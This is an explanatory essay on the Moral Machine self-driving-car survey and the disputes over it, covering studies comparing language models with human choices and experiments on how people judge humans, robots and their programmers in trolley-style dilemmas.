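Bonnefon and colleagues could vary only a few features of a crash at a time. Real victims differ in many ways at once, and combining a dozen features produces millions of scenarios, too many for an ordinary survey to test. The Moral Machine solved this problem by attracting an enormous number of volunteers.

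A visitor saw two drawings side by side, under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" One drawing showed who would die if the car stayed on course, and the other showed who would die if it swerved. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. If the drawings were unclear, they could click a button to read a description. In one example from Awad and colleagues, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

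Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was completely random. The other twelve covered six features of the victims, with two dilemmas for each:

- species (humans or pets)
- number (more or fewer)
- age (young or elderly)
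- sex (women or men)
- fitness (fit or large)
- social status (higher or lower)

The software also randomised whether a group would die if the car stayed on course or if it swerved, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These three features of the situation bring the total to nine factors.

Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions on the site, or about 17 each. They came from 233 countries and territories and could use the site in ten languages. After each session, visitors saw how their choices compared with everyone else's and could share the result on social media.

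### How a preference becomes a number

A visitor who spares a boy and lets an old man die may care about age, or may have noticed that the old man was crossing on red. To separate such influences, Awad and colleagues used the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which measures how much one feature changes the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other features. Let a feature take the value A or B, and let *z* stand for a particular combination of everything else in the scene. Then

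AMCE = Σ [P(spared | A, *z*) − P(spared | B, *z*)] × P(*z*)

with the sum running over all combinations *z*. An AMCE of 0 means that the feature makes no difference on average. An AMCE of 1 means that the visitor always spares A.

For age, the AMCE was 0.49, which is the probability of sparing the young minus the probability of sparing the elderly. Visitors must spare exactly one of the two groups in an age dilemma, so these probabilities add up to 1. If *p* is the probability of sparing the young, then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, which gives *p* = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the young in roughly three out of four such dilemmas.

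The average does not show how opinion is distributed. An AMCE of 0.49 would arise if every visitor spared the young about three times in four, but also if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing the young half the time. In the second case, most people would want a car that ignores age, yet the AMCE would still look like a strong preference for children. The main dispute about the survey became whether actual opinion resembles the second case.

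### What visitors preferred, and where

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Sparing people who crossed legally came next. Visitors also tended to spare people of higher status, fit people and women. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

Awad and colleagues also compared each character's chance of being spared with an ordinary adult's. Visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and the girl's chance was 0.15 higher than an adult's. They were least likely to spare the cat, followed by the criminal and then the dog, which ranked slightly above the criminal.

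Moral Machine visitors gave almost equal priority to passengers and pedestrians. Earlier surveys found that people want their own car to protect them, but Moral Machine visitors were judging somebody else's car. The site therefore measured only one side of the social dilemma, people's approval of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save others.

Visitors' characteristics made little difference to their preferences. In an analysis of 492,921 visitors who completed an optional questionnaire, none of six traits (age, education, sex, income, political views and religious views) shifted any preference by as much as 0.1. Both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

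Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar preferences, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Typical members | How it differed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Generally between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
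| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for women, the young, the fit and people of higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The clustering method will sort any set of countries into groups, so the clusters need outside support. They matched an existing map of world cultures better than random groupings did. They also reappeared when the researchers kept only visitors who had relied on the pictures, which rules out translation as the cause. The clusters describe differences in how strong preferences are, so an Eastern country with a weaker preference for sparing the young can still prefer to spare them.

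These differences correlated with national characteristics. Visitors from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger group, and visitors from collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older people, cared less about saving the young. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Those from countries with more economic inequality differed more in how they treated high-status and low-status characters, and those from countries where women have better prospects for health and survival favoured female characters more. The further a country was from the United States in cultural values, the more its visitors' choices differed from those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49.

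The other rank correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in countries' ranks, and countries that differ in wealth also differ in many other ways. Awad and colleagues don't claim to have found causes. They use the correlations mainly as a sign that the data reflect something real about each place, since careless clicking would not correlate with national inequality statistics.

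### Who the visitors were

People took the Moral Machine survey because they had heard of it and wanted to try it. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women, and most visitors were in their twenties or thirties and had gone to college. The sample of millions makes the random error tiny (0.0008 for the age effect), but it doesn't correct any bias caused by who chose to answer.

In response, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the census on sex, age, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and rank, except the small one concerning passengers and pedestrians. They add that their visitors probably resemble the first buyers of self-driving cars. That helps with worries about sales, but not much if the people at risk are supposed to have a say, because an elderly pedestrian in a country with poor internet access faces the same cars as everyone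 else.

Reweighting also cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as the traits that lead someone to enjoy a game about fatal crashes. Better evidence comes from Bigman and Gray (2020), two of the survey's critics. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they gave simplified versions of the choices to Americans and Britons recruited to resemble their national populations, and they report that the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Self-selection therefore seems not to have distorted the overall results much in these two rich Western countries. These studies include no comparable check for a country with 101 respondents.

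### The option the survey left out

Bigman and Gray's main complaint was that visitors had to choose whom to save, so someone who thinks a car should ignore a victim's sex had no way to say so. In their first study, with 2,352 people, they gave one group the usual two options and the other group those two plus a third, which was to treat both lives equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of people who had to pick saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

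In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 people chose between two cars. The first considered only the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The second also considered age, sex and status. Nearly 90% wanted the first car on the road. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

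The survey's makers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which objects to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. Two options mentioned killing ("Kill children and save elderly people"), while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. They argue that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained above 80% for sex, fitness and status, so for those features the wording changed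 the size of the result but did not reverse it.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted to ignore a feature could choose on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. Some evidence suggests that they did. Bigman and Gray's two-option question about men and women gave people no other basis for choosing, and its 87.7% is equivalent to an AMCE of about 0.75. Sex was among the weaker factors in the Moral Machine, where visitors could use the traffic signal to decide instead.

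Their best evidence, previously unpublished, comes from 585,531 visitors who adjusted sliders after finishing a session to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. For species, number, age and legality, the most common position was away from the midpoint, in the same direction as the visitors' choices in the scenarios. For sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the midpoint. The sliders and the choices clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had spared executives over homeless people but indicated on the slider that status should not matter.

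The sliders are also flawed, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Awad and colleagues tried to address this by looking separately at visitors who had moved the relevant slider. But visitors who were happy with a slider that started in the middle had no reason to move it, so this stricter test drops some of the people who favour equality.

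An instruction to treat people "equally" is also too vague for a car to follow. If the car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, treating them equally might mean tossing a coin, or it might mean staying on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced that option with three definite rules that ignore who the victims are: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The 102 participants accepted the impartial option most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%).

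The table compares what people said about personal features under each method. The last two columns give the share of participants who chose equal or impartial treatment.

| Feature | Moral Machine choices favoured | Most common slider position | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, weakly | Equality | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Fitness | The fit, weakly | Equality | 88.8% | not asked |
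| Social status | Higher status | Equality | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | The young, strongly | Save the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Bigman and Gray were right about sex, fitness and status. Most people, including most of the visitors who used the sliders, do not want a car to consider these traits, so a programmer who copied the Moral Machine's averages would give people something they reject. People seem to be divided about age, and many may not have a settled view. Support for ignoring age was 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's first study, but it fell as the wording became more concrete, until a majority of Paulo and colleagues' small sample preferred to save the child.

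### Certain deaths and unlimited time

In the Moral Machine, the car always identifies who is in front of it and predicts exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. Visitors could take as long as they liked to answer, though the researchers discarded the 33,838 answers that took more than 30 minutes.

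The lack of a time limit is a fault only if the survey is meant to predict what drivers do, since programmers choose a car's rules without time pressure. A more reasonable complaint is that visitors had no particular reason to take their time. They were playing a game with cartoon figures and could finish a session in a couple of minutes.

Certainty is a more serious problem. In answer to it, Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, separates two things that a car needs in order to decide under risk. One is a *credence* in each way the world might be, such as a 30% credence that a pedestrian will step out. The other is a *utility*, a number for how good or bad each outcome would be. In the standard theory, the car should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

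EU(action) = Σ credence(world) × utility(outcome of the action in that world)

In Keeling's view, trolley cases help only with the utilities, by showing which considerations should count, such as whether it matters that the car kills someone instead of letting them die. The credences come from sensors and statistics. Uncertainty is therefore an additional problem, and it doesn't change the question about values.

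This is a good defence of trolley cases as a philosopher's tool, but the Moral Machine's numbers can't replace the utilities because, like the values of life from the driving experiments, they measure only how often people choose one victim over another. Suppose that staying on course carries a 30% risk of killing a child, while swerving carries a 50% risk of killing an elderly man. If only these deaths count, the car should swerve if the child's death is more than 1.67 times as bad as the man's (0.5 divided by 0.3). The 74.5% alone doesn't show whether visitors consider a child's death slightly worse, in which case the car should stay on course, or three times as bad, in which case it should swerve.

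### Whether trolley cases can guide engineers

Other critics say the whole exercise is a distraction. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) opens with a typical case, in which a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel and the car must either run the person over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Himmelreich argues that the assumptions behind such cases conflict, because a car with enough control to choose a victim can usually avoid the crash altogether.

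Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez make a related objection, which Keeling quotes. They argue that the main safety goal for any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm, and that the improvements people rightly expect from self-driving cars are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". An engineer with a spare month would save more lives by making the car better at spotting cyclists at dusk than by deciding whether it should save a doctor over an executive.

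Keeling replies that such cases can happen. On a two-lane bridge, for instance, an oncoming bus might swerve into the car's lane, leaving the car to hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. But his defence of trolley cases as idealisations doesn't depend on whether they happen, and he grants for the sake of argument that cars will never meet one.

Keeling answers De Freitas and his co-authors with a trolley case of his own. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. The car could instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but deflecting the skid. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist, but most people would say that it may brake. The imaginary case therefore shows that something besides the amount of harm must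 count. Keeling says it is a mistake to criticise trolley cases for not improving a car's software, because that isn't their purpose.

He is right about that, but he reads his opponents uncharitably. De Freitas and his co-authors call harm avoidance the *main* goal, which leaves room for other things to matter morally. They could agree that the car shouldn't ram the motorcyclist and still think that engineers should spend almost all of their time on other problems. The survey's makers would accept much of this too. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan begin *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) from the premise that everyone wants the cars to save lives.

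Reasoning about dilemmas can lead to a rule that engineers could use. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that one should divert the trolley in the standard case, but concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. The argument relies on how traffic distributes moral and legal responsibility, which the trolley case leaves out. A car could follow this rule without knowing anybody's age. The Moral Machine's averages would hardly have suggested the rule, since visitors gave staying on course less weight than any other factor. People in Paulo and colleagues' study, however, preferred staying on course to the other impartial rules.

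Records of real crashes could help show how much engineering effort dilemmas deserve. Human drivers make poor witnesses, but a self-driving car can store what its sensors detected and which paths its software considered. For a large sample of serious crashes and near misses, investigators would need to know whether the car could still take at least two paths in the last second or two, whether those paths endangered different people, and whether the car had identified those people correctly. They could then replay each event in a simulator, once with the car braking hard in its lane and once with a rule for choosing between victims, and compare the injuries.

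If almost no event offered such a choice, or if braking did just as well, Himmelreich and De Freitas would be right about engineering, and the Moral Machine's scenarios would have little practical use. If the choice changed who got hurt in even a few crashes per thousand, a large fleet would face it regularly and its makers would need a considered rule. No count of crashes would refute Keeling's point about what trolley cases can teach. (How a car should divide smaller risks among road users is a separate question.)

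### Language models measured against the survey

Researchers now put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the models' answers with people's. The survey's makers did not plan for this use of their data in 2016.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations this way. The open models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and the closed ones were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. About 95% dated from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems. Each model judged 10,000 generated scenarios, or 5,000 if it wrote out long reasoning before answering.

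From a model's answers Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs, one for each factor, just as Awad and colleagues had done for people. The distance between a model and the human average is then

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where each *m* is one of the model's AMCEs and each *h* is the human AMCE for the same factor. A distance of 0 would mean that the model weighs all nine factors exactly as the average visitor did.

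Larger models came closer to the human average. The distance *D* fell roughly in proportion to *S* to the power −0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer (10^−0.10 is about 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially small ones, but newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

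Takemoto describes the trend as the emergence of more reliable moral judgment. The distance can't support that description, because it doesn't distinguish impartiality about age from near-total disregard for the old. A model that matches the human average on everything except age, which it ignores, has a distance of 0.49. A model that matches on everything else but has an age AMCE of 0.98, which means that it sacrifices the elderly in 99% of age dilemmas, has the same distance.

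The human average is a doubtful target for a model. It includes the preference for sparing high-status people, which visitors disowned when they reached the sliders. A model would therefore be closer to the average if it favoured executives over homeless people than if it treated them alike. The average also combines people who disagree, so it may describe hardly anybody. As Takemoto acknowledges, it mostly reflects visitors from Western countries, so a model could be close to it but far from what people in the Eastern cluster prefer.

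The larger models may get so close because they absorbed the survey's main results, which appeared in newspapers around the world. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the scenarios, because the nine factors combine in too many ways. But a model that had absorbed the finding that people prefer to save the young could apply it to any scenario, even one it had never seen. Takemoto cautions that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgment in practice.

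Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) also studied the social dilemma in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They trained one version on the choices of a purely self-interested player in economic games, and another on the choices of a player who also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Both versions approved of cars that save the larger number of people. When asked about buying such a car, the self-interested version became less willing if family members would be riding in it, much as people do. The other version's stated willingness stayed the same whoever was on board. The original GPT-4o consistently put other people's lives ahead of its own, though it faced no actual risk.

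Lu and colleagues produced these differences with only a small set of artificial examples. A developer can apparently train a model either to share people's reluctance to buy the self-sacrificing car or not to share it, and comparing the model with survey answers gives no reason to prefer either version.

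## Judging a human and a robot that make the same choice

The Moral Machine asked what a self-driving car should do in a crash but not what a human driver should do in the same crash, so its results don't show whether people want the same choice from both. When people think a human should do one thing and a machine in the same situation should do another, researchers call the difference a *value fork*. Wherever such forks exist, an engineer who copies good human conduct will build a machine that people object to.

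### A runaway train in a mine

To test whether people judge humans and robots differently, researchers describe the same dilemma to everyone and change only who faces it. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first such comparison, from two online experiments with 316 people. In the story, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a switch in a coal mine that sends trains onto one of two rails. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and is about to crash into a wall, which would kill them all. On the side rail, the train would slow down and the four would live, but it would kill a miner working there who is wearing a headset to block out the noise.

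While the train is still moving, participants say whether it is morally permissible to switch it onto the side rail. Then they learn what the repairman or the robot did and rate on a slider how much blame it deserves. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) explains why these two answers can differ. A *norm judgment* concerns what an agent may or should do, and people can make it before anything has happened. A *blame judgment* comes afterwards and also depends on whether the agent acted on purpose, could have done otherwise and had good reasons. Someone may think that the repairman should have thrown the switch and still hardly blame him for freezing. Strictly speaking, people show a value fork only when their norm judgments for the human and the robot differ.

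In 2015, Malle and colleagues reported that participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to divert the train and sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the repairman if it did nothing. Most thought the repairman was allowed to divert the train, yet they blamed him more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

The evidence for a difference in norms was weak from the start. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment, which had 127 participants, and found that 73.5% had thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train and 65.4% for the repairman. With so few participants, a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. Komatsu and colleagues also mention later American replications, unpublished at the time, in which the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

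### The same dilemma in Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues had reason to expect Japan to be different. People there tend to keep the same social relationships for life, and the Moral Machine researchers had proposed that this makes them more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. Nobody has such relationships with a robot, so Japanese participants could be expected to let a robot make this sacrifice even though they would not let a human make it.

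The first experiment used the mine train story in Japanese, with 503 people. The second ran simultaneously in Japan and the United States and used a more gruesome version, in which the repairman or robot can stop the train only by opening a chute, and a miner working there would fall through it and die. In Japan, more people allowed the robot to intervene than allowed the human, both for the switch (64.7% for the robot and 54.8% for the human) and for the chute (50.6% and 39.7%). Americans allowed the robot and the human to open the chute at similar rates (54.8% and 56.8%).

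There may be a value fork of about 10 points in Japan. The chute result shows why that could matter. An engineer who followed the majority view about humans would build a robot that leaves the chute shut, while one who followed the slim majority view about robots would build one that opens it. The comparison between countries is less secure. The Japanese participants in the second experiment were students with an average age of 21 who took part as coursework, and 70% of them were men. The Americans were online workers with an average age of nearly 37. Age or student life could explain some of the apparent cultural difference.

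Blame followed the same pattern in both countries. The table gives the average blame in each experiment, where a higher number means more blame.

| Experiment | Human intervenes | Robot intervenes | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

Participants blamed both the human and the robot more for killing the one miner than for letting the four die. The difference was larger for the human. In the chute story, doing nothing reduced blame by about 27 points for the human and 19 for the robot. The table doesn't support the common summary of this research, that we blame humans for acting and robots for failing to act.

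In the Japanese switch experiment, most people thought the robot was allowed to divert the train, but they blamed it more for doing so than for standing by. This puts a designer in an awkward position, because people's stated norms would allow a robot that throws the switch, but a company that wanted to avoid blame would build one that stands by.

The robot's extra blame for inaction was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers are spread) in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. In the second experiment, the gap was larger among Japanese participants (0.42) than among Americans (0.24), and the American gap was not statistically significant on its own. However, the American sample was smaller, and a previous American study of the chute story had found a gap of 0.43. The gap was much larger, at about 17 points in both countries, among people who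 had said that the agent was allowed to intervene and then learned that it had done nothing.

Komatsu and colleagues calculated these averages after dropping participants who refused to treat a robot as something one can blame. These participants wrote that it is just a machine, or that the blame belongs to whoever programmed it. In the second experiment, they made up 151 of the 703 people who had read about a robot. The researchers had no equivalent reason to drop anyone who had read about a human, so the exclusions could bias the comparison, as they could in Frank and colleagues' online study of hurried decisions.

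Suppose the 151 people left out would all have given the robot no blame, and were spread evenly over the two decisions. The robot's average blame for doing nothing would fall from 23.7 to about 18.6, compared with 14.3 for the human, which would cut the gap by about half. Its average for intervening would fall to about 33, well below the human's 41.2. Even on this extreme assumption, people would blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing. But the claim that they blame robots and humans equally for intervening depends on leaving out those who won't blame robots.

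Malle and colleagues returned to the question in a 2025 paper with thirteen studies. According to *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), they found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-like dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for inaction. This makes the difference in blame the best-replicated finding in this line of work. The 2015 finding that people apply different norms to humans and robots has mostly not been replicated in the switch dilemma, except perhaps in Japan.

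In other dilemmas, people do hold humans and robots to different standards. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as in the footbridge dilemma. Fewer people thought that a human should make the sacrifice than thought that a robot should. Chen and Xie also cite evidence that when scarce resources must be shared out, people more often want a machine than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest benefit. Following Kneer and Viehoff, they think that the ordinary switch dilemma is poorly suited to finding such differences, because most people already favour saving the larger number whether a human or a robot is at the switch.

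### Pictures and phrases that change the result

The description "state-of-the-art repair robot" leaves readers to imagine what the robot looks like, so Malle and Scheutz used drawings in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* Participants saw a human, a robot that looked like a machine, a robot with a human-like body, or a stationary AI system with no body. The pattern of blame differed between robots and humans only when the robot looked mechanical, although the mechanical and humanoid robots had identical descriptions. People apparently judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human.

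Later evidence complicates this. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures after the chute story and asked which came closest to the robot they had imagined. Their choice was unrelated to how much they had blamed the robot. A 2021 study by Laakasuo and colleagues found that giving a robot human-like facial features made people rate its decisions as less moral than those of either a human or a plainer robot. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues suggest in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that the studies may disagree because one varied the robot's whole body and the other only its face, or because they measured different things, blame and morality. These results give little reason to build a humanoid robot in the hope that people will judge it more leniently.

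The wording of the story matters at least as much. The usual text says that the agent can "switch the train onto the side rail". Malle and Scheutz note that the gap between how people judge robots and humans can disappear if the text describes the same action but emphasizes the victim, for instance by saying that the agent can "direct the train toward the single miner".

The verbs used to describe a robot may also affect how people judge it. The robot in the mine "recognizes" that the miners will die and "decides" what to do, as if it had a mind like the repairman's. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* examines such language in seven experiments with short written stories. When the stories used mental terms for the robot, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the paper removed those terms and also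 clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and people gave more praise and saw more intention when things went well. It is hard to say which of the two changes caused the reversal. Still, results from stories in which the robot recognizes and decides things may be a poor guide to how people will judge an actual robot.

### Adding the engineers to the story

In the studies so far, the story mentions no company that made the robot, no programmer and no instruction to save the larger number. Real machines have all of these, and Chen and Xie wanted to know whether people would judge the robot differently if the story mentioned them. In August 2025 they gave the mine train dilemma to 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and they registered their main analyses in advance.

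Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stood at the switch, and in the second, the robot did. The third was like the second but added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth also included the engineers, and participants who read it answered whether the engineers may program the robot to divert the train and whether they should. Participants who read the other versions answered the same two questions about the repairman or the robot diverting the train.

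| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged it exactly as permissible for the robot to divert the train as for the repairman. Slightly more people thought the robot *should* divert it, but that difference could well be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval on both questions, even though the robot, the lever and the miners were the same.

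Chen and Xie compared pairs of conditions ten times, and that many tests can produce some low p-values by luck alone. If we allow for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by ten, which is probably too strict, only the comparison between the robot and the engineers on what they should do passes. Pooling the two versions that mention the engineers and comparing them with the two that don't gives a gap of about 9 points on each question. With some 500 people on either side, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so mentioning the engineers very likely has some effect. The narrower claim that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a *repairman* is less certain, because those differences (about 8 points on each question) are on the edge of significance.

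Chen and Xie did not find a difference between the repairman and the robot, but they described the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner", which is nearly the phrase that had made the blame gap disappear in the earlier work. They didn't ask about blame, so their experiment can't confirm or contradict that gap. But a neutral phrase might have produced somewhat different answers about the robot and the man.

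Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that these people see a tragic choice, in which the ban on killing still holds but the duty to save the four outweighs it. Some of the 89 may have answered carelessly, but a survey with only one of these questions would have counted them all as simply for or against diverting the train.

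### Three targets for one machine

Chen and Xie draw a general problem from this. Someone who wants a machine to act in line with human values can aim at any of three standards:

- how a human should act in the situation
- how a machine should act in it
- how a designer should program a machine to act in it

Research on value forks had compared only the first two. If the third differs from both, an engineer who asks the public for guidance will get an answer that depends on whom the question was about. Chen and Xie warn that people may accept the behavior of a machine built to the second standard until they learn that somebody programmed it to behave that way.

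Surveys of opinion on self-driving cars have mixed these standards without much comment. The Moral Machine asked about the car, while Bonnefon and colleagues asked, in one of their questions, how manufacturers should program it. If the mine train result carries over to cars, the Moral Machine overstated how many people want manufacturers to program a car to kill one person to save several. Chen and Xie did not test cars, however, and their scenario with four miners is very different from traffic.

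In their own experiment, a clear majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so an engineer who followed the majority would write the same rule whichever standard he aimed to meet. The choice of standard matters when opinion is nearly even, as it was about the chute, or when a programmer cares how large the objecting minority is.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop in approval. One is that programming turns a single exception into a rule. A repairman who diverts the train is responding to an emergency, while engineers decide beforehand that the robot will kill one to save four in every such case. Like the makers of Kamm's imaginary ambulance, the engineers have time to reflect, and people may expect more of a decision made that way. The other explanation is that participants object to handing the decision to a machine, and mentioning the programmers reminds them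 that somebody chose to do so.

Participants explained their answers in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie had a language model sort the explanations by theme. Objections to robots making such decisions appeared in 7.6% of the answers about the plain robot, 12.4% of those about the programmed robot and 5.6% of those about the engineers. The dislike of delegation might therefore account for about half of the drop for the programmed robot. It can't easily explain the drop for the engineers, because people raised it less often there than with the plain robot. The standing-rule explanation fits that drop better. This evidence is thin because a model did the sorting and the analysis was exploratory.

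Chen and Xie could have added a version of the story in which a human repairman follows company instructions to save the larger number. If approval fell for him too, the cause would be the standing rule or the presence of a company in the story, rather than the robot. The experiment also didn't specify what "programmed" means. People might judge engineers who wrote an explicit rule more severely than engineers who trained a system on examples and never considered the case.

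The standard for designers seems the most relevant of the three to an engineer, because it concerns the decision the engineer faces. Unlike the other two, it also allows the answer that the engineers should never have put the robot at the switch. A person can consistently believe this and also think that the robot, once there, should divert the train.

### Whether a machine should decide at all

In the nine experiments of *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked people whether a machine is an appropriate decision-maker, rather than what it should decide. In the first, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make them in a new car model. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the appropriateness of the human making these decisions at 4.33 on average, and of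 the program making them at 2.80.

That difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for this research and more than four times the blame gap in the mine. Parole decisions gave a similar result, with 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a computer called CompNet.

In later experiments, Bigman and Gray fixed the outcome to test whether people objected to the computer just because they assumed it would decide badly. In one, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him. His parents can't be reached, so either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the boy dies. Participants rated the computer's role in the decision at 1.91 and the doctor's at 2.81. The aversion to machines making such decisions also appeared in stories about missile strikes, and it persisted in versions where everything turned out well.

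Bigman and Gray explain the aversion through *mind perception*, the way people attribute minds to others. Earlier research had found that people do this along two dimensions: *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and *experience*, the capacity to feel, including pain and fear. Participants gave CompNet a middling score for agency (2.73 out of 5) and almost the lowest possible score for experience (1.20). The parole committee scored nearly 4 on both.

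They then tested whether these ratings could account statistically for the difference in permission. In the surgery experiment, once they took perceived mind into account, it no longer made a reliable difference whether a doctor or a computer had decided. In the parole experiment some of the difference remained. Such a test can't show which way the influence runs, and people who already dislike the idea of a computer deciding about parole may for that reason rate its mind lower. The surgery story had also told participants outright that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". (When the researchers removed a similar phrase from the missile story, the results barely changed.)

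The experiments that tried to reduce the aversion are more telling. If people reject machines because machines can't feel, they should object less to a machine that seems to have feelings. But when Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more able to feel in one study, the aversion did not change. Making the machine seem more expert did reduce it, but only when the story made the machine's advantage very obvious. The aversion also fell when the machine only gave advice and a human made the final decision. These results favour the simpler explanation, that people want competence and a human in charge, over the explanation that they want a decision-maker that can suffer as they do.

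The computers in these stories were fictional, and the participants answered several years before conversational AI became an everyday tool. People asked today may be less averse to machines making these choices. But Chen and Xie found that how much people knew about AI, how often they used it and whether they had any training in it made no difference to their judgments of the mine train. Those judgments were about what the robot should do, so familiarity could still affect whether people want it there.

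### Why people might blame a robot more for standing by

Bigman and Gray's explanation doesn't fit the mine case well. A general distrust of mindless machines should lower people's opinion of the robot whatever it does, but those willing to judge it gave it extra blame only when it did nothing. The Japanese participants are also a problem for the theory, because they attributed more agency and experience to robots than the Americans did and trusted the robot more, yet showed at least as large a blame gap.

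Komatsu and colleagues think the difference depends on how easily people can put themselves in the agent's place. Most of us can imagine standing at the lever, horrified and unable to kill a man. We can't imagine a robot feeling this way, so we don't excuse its inaction. When an agent diverts the train, the reason is plain and we need less sympathy to understand the choice, which may be why the difference disappears in that case. Sundvall and colleagues add that people may wonder why anybody gave the job to a robot that does nothing in an emergency.

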